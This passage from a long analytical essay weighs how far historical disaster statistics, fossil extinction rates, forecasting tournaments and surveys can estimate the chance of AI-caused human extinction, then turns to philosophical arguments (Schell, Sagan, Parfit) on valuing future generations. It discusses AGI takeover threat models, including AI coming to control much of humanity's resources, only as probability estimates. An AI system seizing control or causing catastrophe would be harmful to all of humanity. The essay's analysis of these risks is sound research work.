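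Both studies give reasons not to take much comfort from the relative calm since 1945. In Cirillo and Taleb's data, conflicts that killed at least five million people came 93 years apart on average, and the gaps varied so much that several quiet decades don't show that such wars have become less likely. Steinhardt's list has no event after the Second World War that killed 1% or more of the world's population. If such events had a 2% chance of happening each year, there would be about a one in five chance of seeing none from 1945 to 2023. He thinks better food production has probably reduced famines permanently, but he attributes the decline in wars to American dominance, which he fears is ending.

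*Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, by Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), covers 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945. They stopped at 1945 because vaccines and effective treatments cut short many later epidemics. They measured each epidemic by its intensity, the number of deaths divided by the world population and by the duration in years. The 1918 influenza had an intensity of 5.7 deaths per thousand people per year. The intensities also followed a power law, and still did when the researchers randomly changed each one by up to half.

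The table compares these slopes with Steinhardt's rule. The sizes are in different units, so only the steepness of the curves is comparable.

| Events | Measure of size | Power | How much rarer an event ten times as large is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disasters of all kinds, Steinhardt's rule | Share killed | 1 | 10 times |
| Epidemics, 1600–1945 | Share killed per year | 0.71 | 5.1 times |
| Armed conflicts, AD 1–2015 | Deaths | 0.67 | 4.6 times |
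| Wars between states, 1823–2003 | Battle deaths | 0.53 | 3.4 times |

All three specialised studies find a heavier tail than Steinhardt does. If they are right, the very largest wars and epidemics dominate the long-run toll, and his rule understates the danger from the most extreme events. The slope of 2.7 from the events since 1500 suggests instead that his rule overstates it.

Marani and colleagues also found that the shape of the curve stays the same but the rate of new epidemics changes. The number of outbreaks per year varied ninefold over the period they studied, and a base rate averaged over five centuries hides changes of that size. An epidemic as intense as the 1918 influenza had a mean recurrence time of 91 years at the outbreak rate of that time, but 400 years at the 2000–2019 rate. If diseases emerged three times as often, which the team thinks environmental change could cause,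 the recurrence time would fall to 127 years.

### Why the curve cannot simply run to the end

A power law has no upper limit, so it assigns some probability to death tolls larger than the human population. Steinhardt's rule, for example, gives an average of one event every 10,000 years that kills at least 200% of humanity. Such events are impossible, but they make up half of the 2% a century that the same formula gives for extinction.

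Extending Clauset's curve to 8.3 billion battle deaths, at the rate of wars in his data, gives a chance of about 1.7% a century of a war that large. But battle deaths are mostly the deaths of soldiers, and most people are not soldiers, so a war could never reach that total however many people it killed. The result is close to the figure from Steinhardt's rule only by coincidence.

Cirillo and Taleb saw the problem in their own results. When the power is 1 or less, the average size of a war is mathematically infinite, because ever larger wars keep pulling it up. If that were true of real wars, they write, the annihilation of the species would be "just a matter of time". It can't be true, since no war can kill more people than there are. They therefore stretched the scale before fitting the curve. For a war with *y* deaths, in a world of *H* people and with a minimum size of *L*, they calculated

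*z* = *L* − *H* × ln((*H* − *y*) ÷ (*H* − *L*))

The stretched scale hardly changes the death tolls of recorded wars. With a world population of 7.2 billion, 70 million deaths remain about 70 million. But 3.6 billion deaths, half of humanity, become 5 billion, the death of 99% becomes 33 billion, and the death of everyone becomes infinite. A curve without an upper limit makes sense on this scale, and the results can then be converted back to actual deaths.

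After that correction, the model's average is finite but higher than the average in the historical data. Among conflicts that killed the equivalent of at least 145,000 people today, the average toll is 36.9 million in the model and 17.7 million in the data. The average in the data is lower because the most destructive possible wars are so rare that few or none have happened yet. This supports the view that people who read history naively will underestimate future danger.

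The same model gives the death of everyone a probability of zero, but this is not reassuring, because the zero comes from the formula, which puts that outcome infinitely far away, and not from evidence about wars. The deadliest conflict in the data, China's Three Kingdoms wars of the second and third centuries, killed about 19% of the world's people over almost a hundred years. Between 19% and 100%, the curve is based only on mathematics. In the passage on war in *Forecasting* (2020), a long survey of forecasting methods, Cirillo writes more generally that the tools can support prudent estimates of extreme risks, but that forecasters should avoid naive extrapolation.

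Press coverage of the epidemic study in 2021 overlooked that advice, crediting the team with a forecast that a pandemic able to end all human life was likely within about 12,000 years. The study's main text contains no such estimate. Putting an intensity of 1,000 deaths per thousand people a year into the published formula gives a similar figure, a recurrence time of about 16,000 years, or 0.6% a century. If everyone died over two years instead of one, the intensity would be half as high and the recurrence time about 10,000 years.

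But that intensity, 175 times that of the 1918 influenza, does not have to mean extinction, because an epidemic that killed 1% of humanity in under four days would also reach it. Marani and colleagues chose intensity partly because it has no upper limit, so they did not have to assume what happens as deaths approach the whole population. The choice suits their purpose of estimating the chance of another pandemic like those of 1918 or 2020, but it means that their curve cannot be used to estimate how likely a pandemic is to kill everybody.

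Extending the curve also faces a physical objection, because it assumes that whatever makes a disaster kill 10% of people instead of 1% keeps working until everyone is dead, even on remote islands. The plague of the 1340s never crossed the Atlantic, and a much deadlier strain would not have either.

### Extinct species

Because humanity has never gone extinct, Steinhardt also looked at other species. The fossil record suggests about one extinction per species per million years, or a 0.01% chance per century for a single species. This is 200 times lower than the figure from his rule. During mass extinctions, the rate rises to between two and ten times the background rate, measured over million-year periods.

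Between about 50,000 and 10,000 years ago, about 34% of mammal species died out, compared with the 4% or so expected from the background rate. The actual losses amount to an extinction risk of roughly 0.1% per century for each species. Losses were heaviest among large mammals and lightest in Africa, where animals had evolved alongside humans. Following a 2006 review by the palaeontologists Paul Koch and Anthony Barnosky, Steinhardt concludes that humans were the main cause in much of the world and that climate change made the losses worse.

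He uses this to explain why most threats do not wipe out a species. A predator that eats nearly all its prey usually starves, and the prey recovers. A disease that kills nearly all its hosts runs out of animals to infect. Extinction becomes likely when the prey has had no time to adapt and the attacker does not depend on it. Early humans met both conditions in Australia and the Americas. The animals there were unfamiliar with humans, who could live on plants and small game while they hunted the last of the large species.

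Extinction rates for other species are a poor guide to the rate for humanity. Humans live on every continent except Antarctica, eat almost anything, number in the billions and can change their behaviour within days of a warning, while many of the species that died out lived on a single island. This suggests that the human rate should be lower. On the other hand, a rate drawn from the fossil record leaves out the dangers that people create for themselves, such as nuclear weapons. The fossil record is also hard to interpret, because fossils usually identify a genus, which is a group of related species, and because a lineage that slowly evolved into something new can look as if it died out.

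Choosing a rate also assumes something about what kind of threat AI is. If AI is one more hazard of the kind species have always faced, 0.01% a century is the natural starting point. If it is more like the arrival of an intelligent new hunter, a better comparison is Australia's animal species, many of which went extinct. Steinhardt says he doesn't know whether more intelligent species tend to drive less intelligent ones to extinction. The closest study he found instead examined whether more intelligent mammals were more likely to survive in that period, and reported that they were.

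### What AI adds

Steinhardt argues that AI shares features with the causes of past catastrophes, such as the ability to copy itself, and expects it to make such catastrophes more common. He also gives reasons for a lower estimate: earlier technologies caused no catastrophe, and AI might help to prevent famines or reduce political unrest. His personal judgement is that AI adds 10 percentage points to the 5% chance of an event that kills at least a tenth of humanity within 25 years.

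That makes 15% in total, of which only 5 points are based on historical data. Steinhardt promised to justify the other 10 in his next post, but his next post on the forum LessWrong, in February 2024, was about using language models to make forecasts. The method is still useful because it separates the part of the estimate based on evidence from the part based on judgement. A reader who thinks AI adds 1 point, or 40, can accept the 5% and dispute only the rest.

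It may be better to measure the rate of catastrophes per doubling of the world economy than per year. Steinhardt notes that the economy has doubled as many times since 1900 as it did in the previous nineteen centuries. If catastrophes came at a steady rate per doubling, they should now be far more frequent per decade than they used to be, and fast growth from AI would make them more frequent still. He doubts that the data show this increase, but he did not test it.

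His 15% is also not an estimate of the chance of extinction. If AI disasters followed the one-over-share rule, a tenth of those that killed at least 10% of humanity would kill everyone, so one of his 10 percentage points would represent extinction. But the rule describes wars, famines and epidemics, and AI disasters may be distributed quite differently. People might contain nearly all of them early, while the few that escaped control continued until they had killed everyone.

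The people most worried about AI have to believe that it could kill everyone without first causing the many smaller catastrophes that the historical curve implies. Evan Hubinger estimates a more than 10% chance that AI kills everyone within a decade, which is about fifty times the chance the rule gives for extinction from all causes over the same period. If his estimate lay on a curve with the same slope, we should expect a disaster that kills at least a tenth of humanity about once a decade, and one that kills at least 1% about once a year. Disasters that large are much rarer than that, so Hubinger could be right only if the risk from AI doesn't follow such a curve.

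## The view that an unprecedented outcome cannot be judged from past events

AI sceptics and people who fear AI agree that extrapolating from past disasters cannot give the odds of extinction. The sceptics conclude that governments should not act on the published probabilities, while those who fear AI conclude that humanity's long survival is no reason to feel safe.

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) say a forecaster can persuade a doubter by counting similar past cases, by calculating from a theory they both accept, or by pointing to a record of good forecasts. They argue that none of these works for extinction through AI.

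People who hold this view accept probability estimates for asteroid impacts. Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can extend the pattern to large ones because the system is purely physical. They use data from nuclear weapons tests to work out how big an impact would raise enough dust to ruin farming worldwide. The risk from AI depends on how the technology will develop and how people will govern it, and nobody has a theory of either that could produce a probability.

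Heidy Khlaaf went further in 2026, objecting that a scientific claim must be open to disproof. Evan Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance of human extinction within a decade is hard to test, because survival to 2036 would be compatible with it and nobody would be left to check it after an extinction. Nate Soares's argument is even harder to test, because he says a self-improving AI would find methods beyond human imagination, so the details don't matter. In a CNN story republished by Scripps News, Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, calls this "handwaving" and says that legislation needs a chain of physical evidence.

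Parts of the forecast can be tested, though. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, breaks risk down into a hazard, the things exposed to it and their vulnerability. He points out that if AI is supposed to kill everyone with an engineered virus, the direct hazard is the virus, and whether it is feasible is a question for scientists outside AI. This answers Khlaaf only where someone names a method.

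People worried about existential risk also argue from the lack of precedent. Bostrom writes in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) that humanity is creating "threats we have no track record of surviving", so its long past offers no strong grounds for confidence. He adds that a risk can be hard to quantify without being negligible. Someone who can't tell whether a cave contains a hungry lion has good reason to stay out, even if the cave is empty.

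Bostrom also argues that people should allow for mistakes in reassuring calculations. Suppose an analysis puts the chance of a disaster at one in a million, but one such analysis in a hundred contains a serious error, and in those cases the true chance is one in a thousand. The overall chance is then about 11 in a million, and about 10 of those 11 come from the possibility of error. Narayanan and Kapoor quote Bostrom on this point and call it reasonable, but they argue that no model can estimate the chance that it is itself wrong, so anyone who follows his advice ends up guessing.

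The two sides disagree about who has to prove their case. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They give the example of a ban on releasing AI models openly, which would harm people who benefit from those models. One reader replied that the uncertainty also applies to the essay's own claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, since this too is a judgement about an unprecedented event. The objection is reasonable, because a rule about the burden of proof may justify not restricting AI without showing that this is safe.

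### What 200,000 years of survival can show

Humanity's past does say something about natural dangers. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years, or 2,000 centuries. If the risk of extinction had always been 2% a century, the figure that comes from extending Steinhardt's rule, the chance of lasting that long would be

0.98²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 3 × 10⁻¹⁸

or about 3 in a billion billion. The natural rate must therefore be far lower.

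In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) used this argument to set a limit on the extinction rate. They assumed a constant rate *μ* per year, so the chance of surviving *t* years is *e*^(−*μt*), and asked how high *μ* could be before humanity's survival so far became implausible. The table gives their yearly figures and the equivalent figures per century.

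| Record of survival | Chance of surviving that long at the limit | Limit per year | Limit per century |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Homo sapiens*, 200,000 years | 1 in a million | 1 in 14,000 | 0.7% |
| *Homo sapiens*, 200,000 years | 1 in 10 | 1 in 87,000 | 0.1% |
| Genus *Homo*, 2 million years | 1 in 10 | 1 in 870,000 | 0.01% |

Even the most cautious upper limit is about a third of the 2% figure, and the true rate could be much lower. A limit of 1 in 87,000 means that at any higher rate, humanity would have had less than a one-in-ten chance of surviving as long as it has. It does not mean that the rate is 90% likely to be lower, because that probability would also depend on what one believed about the rate beforehand.

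The researchers checked the limits against other evidence. Mammal species die out at rates well within the limits for *Homo sapiens*, and *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years. The fossil record contains 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years, about one every 30 million years. Only very large volcanic eruptions seemed to conflict with the limits, because one study estimates that they happen every 17,000 years. But people in South Africa thrived through the biggest eruption of the past two million years, so eruptions of that size need not threaten the whole species.

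The argument works only for dangers that have stayed constant or decreased over human history. This is mostly true of natural epidemics, although air travel could now spread a disease that would once have died out locally. Natural disease could have more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending humanity each year only if modern conditions had made it at least 14 times as dangerous as the most cautious limit allows.

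This reasoning doesn't apply to new technology. People lived without nuclear weapons for nearly all of those 200,000 years, and the time since 1945 is too short to rule out a substantial annual risk. If nuclear weapons had carried a 1% risk of extinction every year since then, humanity would still have had a 44% chance of reaching 2026. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues note that President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 at between one in three and one in two. If only one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction, the risk that year was more than four times their most cautious upper limit on the annual risk from all natural causes combined.

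Ord, one of the three researchers, later estimated in *The Precipice* that the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years is about 1 in 10,000 from all natural risks combined and 1 in 10 from AI. Humanity's record of survival supports the estimate for natural risks, but the estimate for AI is his own judgement.

### Whether survivors can trust their record

Anyone who looks back over human history will find that humanity survived, because otherwise no one would be there to look. This bias is called an observation selection effect. If people would find a record of survival whether the danger had been large or small, that record may not be evidence of how large the danger was.

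*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that the effect makes people underestimate the probability of catastrophes that could have prevented humans from existing. In its simplest example, each of 1,000 Earth-like planets has an even chance of a huge volcanic eruption during some period, and intelligent life survives such an eruption one time in ten. About 500 planets have an eruption, and life survives on 50 of those and on all 500 of the others. Of the 550 planets where anyone is left to study geology, only 50, or 9%, have an eruption in their past. Geologists who took 9% for the true chance would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5.

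The error in estimates based on history grows without limit as the disaster becomes deadlier. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that these estimates deserve no confidence for events certain to kill everyone. They apply this argument mainly to asteroids, supervolcanoes and exploding stars.

The error is very small for disasters like the Black Death. If humanity would survive an event 99 times in 100, the same calculation gives an underestimate of about half a percent, which is far smaller than the uncertainty in the death tolls. Anthropic shadow is therefore no reason to distrust the historical rate of disasters that kill 1% or 10% of people. It matters only for disasters that kill nearly everyone, for which there are no data.

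Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested whether the effect could undermine their limits on the extinction rate. They reasoned that if the rate were very high, the few human lineages that survived to develop science would usually have done so early and would look back on a short history. A long history is therefore still evidence of a low rate. Their simplest model assumes that the ability to study one's own past arises by chance at a constant rate. In that model, correcting for the bias raises the limits by less than a factor of two, however slowly the ability tends to arise.

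The correction fails if science always takes about 200,000 years to appear. Every species that developed science would then have a 200,000-year record, however dangerous its world was. The researchers find such a fixed timescale implausible because biological and cultural change depends partly on chance. They note that art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago but became widespread in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago. If some communities were so far ahead of others, science could presumably have appeared much earlier than it did.

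Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, thinks that estimates based on past eruptions need no correction for the fact that we survived them. He accepts that survivors will tend to see fewer dangerous eruptions than the true rate implies, but argues that life's long survival is also evidence that the rate is low, and that the two effects cancel out.

Suppose the chance of an eruption in each period is either 50% or 5%, and life again survives one eruption in ten. After ten periods, geologists on a living planet find traces of exactly one eruption. Life had a 63% chance of lasting that long at the lower rate and a 0.25% chance at the higher, so survival favours the lower rate by about 250 to 1. Among planets where life has lasted, exactly one eruption is about eight times as likely at the higher rate. Together, these two facts favour the lower rate by about 32 to 1, which is also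 the result for someone who gets one head in ten coin tosses and has to decide whether the chance of heads is 50% or 5%.

Thomas uses the example of a diet study to explain the opposing intuition. A researcher who seeks out ten people aged 100 and finds that none has had a fatal heart attack learns nothing about their diet, because he chose them for having survived. He would have learned a lot if he had picked ten young people at random and all of them had lived to 100. Thomas argues that people who treat humanity's past as uninformative are thinking of the first case. His argument seems right about natural hazards, provided that one's own existence counts as evidence like any other fact.

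Neither side of this dispute can say much about AI, because a selection effect can only distort a record that exists, and there is no record of humanity living alongside machines more capable than people.

### Which past cases AI belongs with

Without a direct record, forecasters look for other events that AI might resemble. Choosing those events always takes judgment, even in ordinary politics. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, who pointed out that a Greek exit from the euro could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency, each with its own base rate.

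In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff collected reference classes for superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people in every domain. He calls the exercise rough and warns that it depends on many judgement calls. The table gives his figures for extinction over fifty years. The averages are weighted because he trusts some cases in each class more than others.

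| AI compared with | What he counted | Range | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known threats to humanity | Estimated odds of extinction from asteroids, bioterrorism and similar causes | 0 to 0.056% | 0.005% |
| Existing AI systems | Serious incidents, extended to one that kills 8 billion people | 0 to 0.1% | 0.07% |
| Consumer products | Share of cars, drugs or meat with serious defects | Almost 0 to 58.5% | 2.3% |
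| Earlier threatening inventions | Extinctions so far, which is none | 0.6% to 6.3% | 3.9% |
| Newly dominant species | Share of other species that died out | 0 to 67% | 6.7% |

The average for newly dominant species is more than 1,200 times the average for known threats. Someone who sees AI as another danger like asteroids will therefore worry far less than someone who compares it to the arrival of humans among large animals. The fifty-year figures don't show which comparison is right.

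His estimate for inventions is above zero even though no invention has ended humanity. This happens because he starts by assuming, in effect, that he has already seen half an extinction and half a harmless case. After *n* harmless inventions, the estimated chance that the next one ends humanity is

0.5 ÷ (*n* + 1)

Seven harmless inventions give a risk of about 6%, and eighty give about 0.6%, close to the ends of his range. The estimate therefore depends on how many past inventions one judges would have looked threatening in advance, and on a starting assumption that there are too few data to correct. Steinhardt used the same record of harmless inventions to argue that AI's novelty alone is a weak reason for alarm, but Freitas-Groff can start from that record and still reach a risk that most governments would take seriously.

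He combines the classes in different ways and gets a chance of between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6 that AGI causes human extinction by 2070. His figures for the share of humanity's present resources that AGI would come to control are much higher, at 5% to 60%. An AI could take over a large part of the economy without killing everyone.

Narayanan and Kapoor object that we cannot learn from extinct animals, industrial revolutions or deadly accidents whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Freitas-Groff offers his figures as a starting point for adjustment, and he thinks they are useful because readers can see which comparison they must rely on to reach a high or low number. That is a fair defence of the list, but the figures differ by a factor of more than 1,600. A range that wide can support almost any policy, so it gives a government little help in choosing one.

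### The numbers people give anyway

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the most elaborate attempt to settle such disagreements, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) reports that the tournament recruited 170 people. About half were superforecasters, people with a strong record in short-term forecasting contests, and half were experts on the dangers in question. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament's 59 questions.

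Participants first made forecasts alone. They then discussed them in groups of only superforecasters or only experts, and later in mixed groups. Finally, they saw other groups' arguments. They could revise their forecasts at each stage. The institute offered prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030. Because it could not score forecasts about 2100 in time, it also rewarded some participants for correctly predicting one another's forecasts.

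The table shows the median forecasts for 2100. In the AI question, a catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years.

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts | Experts' figure as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural pathogen kills more than 1% of humanity within five years | 3.6% | 8.1% | 2.2 |
| Engineered pathogen kills more than 1% of humanity within five years | 4% | 10.3% | 2.6 |
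| AI causes a catastrophe | 2.1% | 12% | 5.6 |
| AI causes extinction | 0.38% | 3% | 7.9 |

The two groups agreed most on natural pandemics, where they had centuries of history to draw on, and least on extinction through AI, where they had none. Some of this may be because different experts forecast different subjects, but Clancy finds the same pattern within biology alone. He estimates that the experts' forecasts imply a yearly death rate from new biological dangers about 20 times as high as the superforecasters' forecasts do, and a yearly risk of extinction about 140 times as high.

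Both groups also thought AI catastrophes would be unusually likely to kill everyone. Dividing the median forecast for extinction by the median forecast for catastrophe gives a rough estimate of the share of AI catastrophes that would end in extinction. That share is about 18% for the superforecasters and 25% for the experts, compared with 10% under Steinhardt's rule for wars, famines and epidemics.

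Members of each group also disagreed with one another. A quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction through AI at 12% or more, and a quarter put it at 0.25% or less. Few participants changed their minds over months of argument. Narayanan and Kapoor found that participants' reasons were speculation that anyone might offer, such as that an AI might cool the planet to make computers run faster and accidentally kill everyone.

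Surveys reach more people but require less effort from each. In 2023, AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The median answer was a 5% chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Other respondents got a version that specified human inability to control AI as the cause, and their median was 10%. The narrower outcome can't be more likely than the broader one, so the wording alone may have doubled the answer. Narayanan and Kapoor add that respondents may not be typical of the field, and that averaging their guesses does not remove a bias that most of them share.

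People interpret estimates of AI risk differently. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would reserve that label for someone whose estimate was about a thousand times lower.

### What a good forecasting record shows

Clancy calls the tournament's forecasts the best available and thinks anyone who rejects them should explain why. His main reason is that many of the participants had proved their skill on other questions. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that the tournament was unusually well run, and they would trust the superforecasters over the experts if they had to choose. But they doubt that skill at forecasting elections or wars makes someone good at forecasting human extinction from AI, just as a good election forecaster has no special authority on whether aliens are about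 to land.

They also show that ordinary scoring can't reveal whether someone exaggerates very small risks. Suppose two forecasters both know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other never goes below 1%, even when the truth is one in a million. To be 95% sure from their scores which is better, you would need around a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and around a trillion under another, more than any human forecaster will ever make.

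The difference between a 1% chance of everyone dying and a one-in-a-million chance matters a great deal for policy, because the first means 10,000 times as many expected deaths. A forecaster with an excellent record could still be wrong by that much.

One common scoring rule may encourage forecasters to exaggerate. It imposes an unlimited penalty for giving no chance to an event that then happens, but only a small one for saying 1% when the true probability is far lower. Narayanan and Kapoor think a forecaster considering a wide range of estimates will therefore tend to report one near the top. They also suspect that people who already fear AI are more likely to take up AI safety or forecasting. These are good reasons to suspect that the estimates are too high, but they don't show by how much, and Narayanan and Kapoor deliberately leave out reasons why forecasters might give estimates that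 are too low.

The Forecasting Research Institute scored the tournament questions that had come due by 2025 and found that the superforecasters and experts had done about equally well overall. Both groups had underestimated how quickly AI would improve at difficult mathematics, the superforecasters by more. These results weaken the case for automatically preferring the superforecasters' lower figures for AI risk. They do not show that the experts' 3% estimate is right, because someone can foresee rapid progress in mathematics and still misjudge whether AI will kill people.

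Narayanan and Kapoor think it is more useful to forecast milestones of this kind, along with effects on jobs and military spending, because these forecasts can be checked often enough to show who is good at making them. They warn that forecasters need to define the milestones carefully, since an AI can pass an exam without being able to do the job the exam is for.

A probability of extinction also combines the danger with people's response to it. An astronomer can estimate the risk from an asteroid by assuming that nobody tries to deflect it. There is no obvious equivalent for AI, because the people who build it also work on making it controllable as they go. Two forecasters might both put the risk at 1%, one because she thinks the technology is harmless and the other because he expects governments to restrict it in time. They would give a minister opposite advice about whether to restrict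 it.

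## The view that extinction differs in kind because it removes future generations

We can ask how bad extinction would be without estimating its odds. The Oxford philosopher Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, points out that billions of people will die even if humanity survives, many of them horribly and too young. So the deaths alone can't account for everything people find terrible about extinction. It seems to matter that, if humanity survives, other people will outlive those who die.

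The best-known explanation is that extinction would also prevent future generations from existing. Jonathan Schell, Carl Sagan and Derek Parfit each wrote a version of this argument in the early 1980s with nuclear war in mind. The argument applies equally to AI because it depends on extinction itself, whatever the cause.

### Schell's second death

Schell, an American journalist, published articles on nuclear weapons in the *New Yorker* in February 1982 and soon turned them into a book. In *The End of the Future*, the philosopher McMahan (1982) credited the articles with inspiring much of the American campaign against the arms race.

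Schell (1982), in *The Fate of the Earth*, feared that a nuclear war would damage the natural world so badly that people could no longer live in it, though he admitted that nobody knew whether it would. He did not expect the bombs themselves to kill everyone. Such a war would cause everyone alive to die early, and it would also bring what he called "the second death", the death of humanity itself, which would prevent all later generations from existing.

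To separate the two losses, he imagined two disasters. In one, a nuclear war kills billions of people, but a few million survive on a habitable Earth, and their descendants may one day restore the old population. In the other, a substance makes everyone sterile but does no other harm, so nobody dies early, but the population gradually falls to zero. Anyone who finds the second disaster at least as bad as the first has accepted that a death toll doesn't measure everything bad about a disaster. Part of the second disaster's horror, though, comes from harm to the living. Many people would want children and be unable to have them, and the last generation would grow old with nobody to look after it.

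Schell claimed that the risk of extinction is "categorically different from, and immeasurably greater than, that of any other risk". He argued by mathematical analogy that although the chance of extinction may be small, the stake is "humanly speaking, infinite", and a fraction of infinity is still infinite. He concluded that people should treat the possibility of extinction as if it were a certainty.

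Taken literally, the analogy makes the stake infinite. A 50% chance of extinction would then be no worse than one chance in a trillion, and a treaty that reduced the risk from one to the other would achieve nothing. Schell also argued that humanity can never unlearn how to build nuclear weapons, so every policy leaves some risk. With an infinite stake, all policies would therefore be equally bad, including the global political settlement he wanted. His case is stronger if the stake is very large but finite.

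### Sagan's 500 trillion people

A year later, the astronomer Carl Sagan put a finite number on the loss from extinction. Until then, several hundred million deaths had seemed a reasonable upper limit for a nuclear war, and some people argued that killing everyone would be only about ten times as bad. In *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe*, Sagan (1983) replied that any numerical measure of extinction should include the people who would never be born.

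He assumed that the population stays constant, that people live for about 100 years and that humanity lasts ten million years, which he considered typical of a successful species. He did not state the population, but his total implies about five billion, slightly more than were alive at the time:

10 million years ÷ 100 years = 100,000 lifetimes

100,000 × 5 billion = 500 trillion people

He compared this with a war that kills hundreds of millions. If the war kills 500 million, the multiplier is

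500 trillion ÷ 500 million = 1 million

Extinction is therefore ten times as bad as such a war if only living people count, and a million times as bad if future people count too. The deaths of the five billion people then alive would add only 0.001% to the total.

The same method gives 830 trillion future people for today's population of 8.3 billion. If those people are counted, extinction would be about 12 million times as large as the Second World War, compared with 119 times by deaths alone.

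The multiplier depends on the assumed lifespan of humanity. It would fall from a million to 100,000 if humanity lasted about a million years, the average for species in the fossil record, and to about 100 if humanity lasted only a thousand years. Sagan's comparison also counts a person who is never born as a loss equal to a death, and it assumes that the smaller war would not reduce the number of people who live later.

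### Parfit's three outcomes

Parfit gave the argument its most influential form. On the closing pages of his book, Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, asks readers to compare three outcomes:

1. Peace.
2. A nuclear war that kills 99% of the people alive.
3. A nuclear war that kills 100%.

Parfit assumes that a war that kills 99% of people would be worse than peace, and that a war that kills everyone would be worse still. He asks which difference is greater. He believes most people would say the difference between peace and the war that kills 99%, but he thinks the difference between 99% and 100% is "very much greater".

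Counting only deaths, most people are right that the difference between peace and the 99% war is greater than the difference between that war and extinction. With today's population, the 99% war would kill about 8.2 billion people, and extinction would kill only another 83 million. Parfit thought the second difference was greater because of how much time may lie ahead. The Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. If this whole possible history were a single day, everything so far would have taken less than a second. Survivors of the 99% war could still have descendants throughout the remaining time, which extinction would rule out.

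Sagan's method shows how little weight future people need for Parfit to be right. If 830 trillion people are still to come, extinction would prevent about 100,000 lives for every death in the 99% war. Even someone who thought preventing a life mattered only a hundred-thousandth as much as a death would find the step from peace to the 99% war about as bad as the step from that war to extinction.

Parfit expected two very different groups to agree with him. Classical utilitarians, who want the greatest possible sum of happiness, would object to extinction because of the happiness lost. People who care little about that sum but a great deal about science, art and progress towards a just world would object because the highest achievements probably lie in the future. Parfit's example was non-religious ethics. He thought very few people had made it their life's work before about 1960, so most of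 its progress might lie ahead.

Parfit presented all this as his belief, without a complete theory behind it. A few pages earlier he admits that he has not found "Theory X", his name for a principle that would explain what we owe to people whose existence depends on our choices. The theory would also have to avoid what he called the Repugnant Conclusion, that an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living would be better than a smaller one living very well. Anyone who values the future by adding up the lives in it risks reaching that conclusion.

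According to the EA Forum page *Derek Parfit*, the passage has nevertheless led many effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money, to focus on the risk of extinction.

### What the argument assumes

Parfit's comparison assumes that the survivors of the 99% war would rebuild. Suppose the chance that they do is *p*, that a rebuilt civilisation would have as good a future as one that never had the war, and that this future is so large that the deaths in the war hardly affect the total. The 99% war then destroys a share 1 − *p* of the future's expected value, and killing the remaining 1% destroys the other *p*. So

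step from 99% to 100% ÷ step from peace to 99% ≈ *p* ÷ (1 − *p*)

If survivors are 99% likely to rebuild, the step from a war that kills 99% of people to extinction is 99 times as large as the step from peace to that war. At 90% it is only nine times as large, and at 50% the two steps are equal. If the survivors would probably fail to rebuild, Parfit's ranking is reversed. Extinction would be just as terrible as before, but the war would be nearly as bad.

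Parfit's argument also depends on humanity having a long future. If something else were bound to end humanity within a few decades, the loss from extinction now would be little more than the lives of those who died. But the future doesn't have to last a billion years. At today's population and with Sagan's 100-year lives, about 83 million people would be born each year. If a person never born counted as much as a death, the step from killing 99% of people to killing everyone would become a greater loss than the step from peace to killing 99% after about 98 years of life at that level.

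The utilitarian version also requires that the future contain more happiness than misery. Otherwise, preventing later generations from existing would count as a benefit, to be weighed against the deaths of people now alive. Mogensen collects reasons to doubt that the future will be good on balance. Parfit wrote in 2011 that our descendants "might, I believe, make the future very good", which falls short of a prediction. The philosopher David Benatar thinks it would be better if no more people came into existence. Others point to the suffering that people inflict on animals, which they expect to continue and perhaps grow, and some worry that people would treat conscious machines no better.

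Finally, the view assumes that future lives count. On the person-affecting view they do not, because people who are never born lose nothing, so Sagan's multiplier falls from a million back to ten. Antinatalists go further. According to *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition* (Roberts, 2025), they hold that choosing extinction would be obligatory even if later people would have been happy and their existence would have harmed nobody.

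McMahan's case for counting future lives, in *Nuclear Deterrence and Future Generations*, starts from the widely accepted judgement that it would be wrong to create a child whose life would be worse than no life at all, because doing so would harm the child. He argues that if being brought into existence can be a harm, it can also be a benefit, and that people have some reason to benefit others. In what he calls a crude sketch, he tries to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion by treating the quality of life and the number of lives as separate values, so that once life becomes bad enough, no increase in numbers can make up for a further decline in quality.

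### Projects, ancestors and humanity itself

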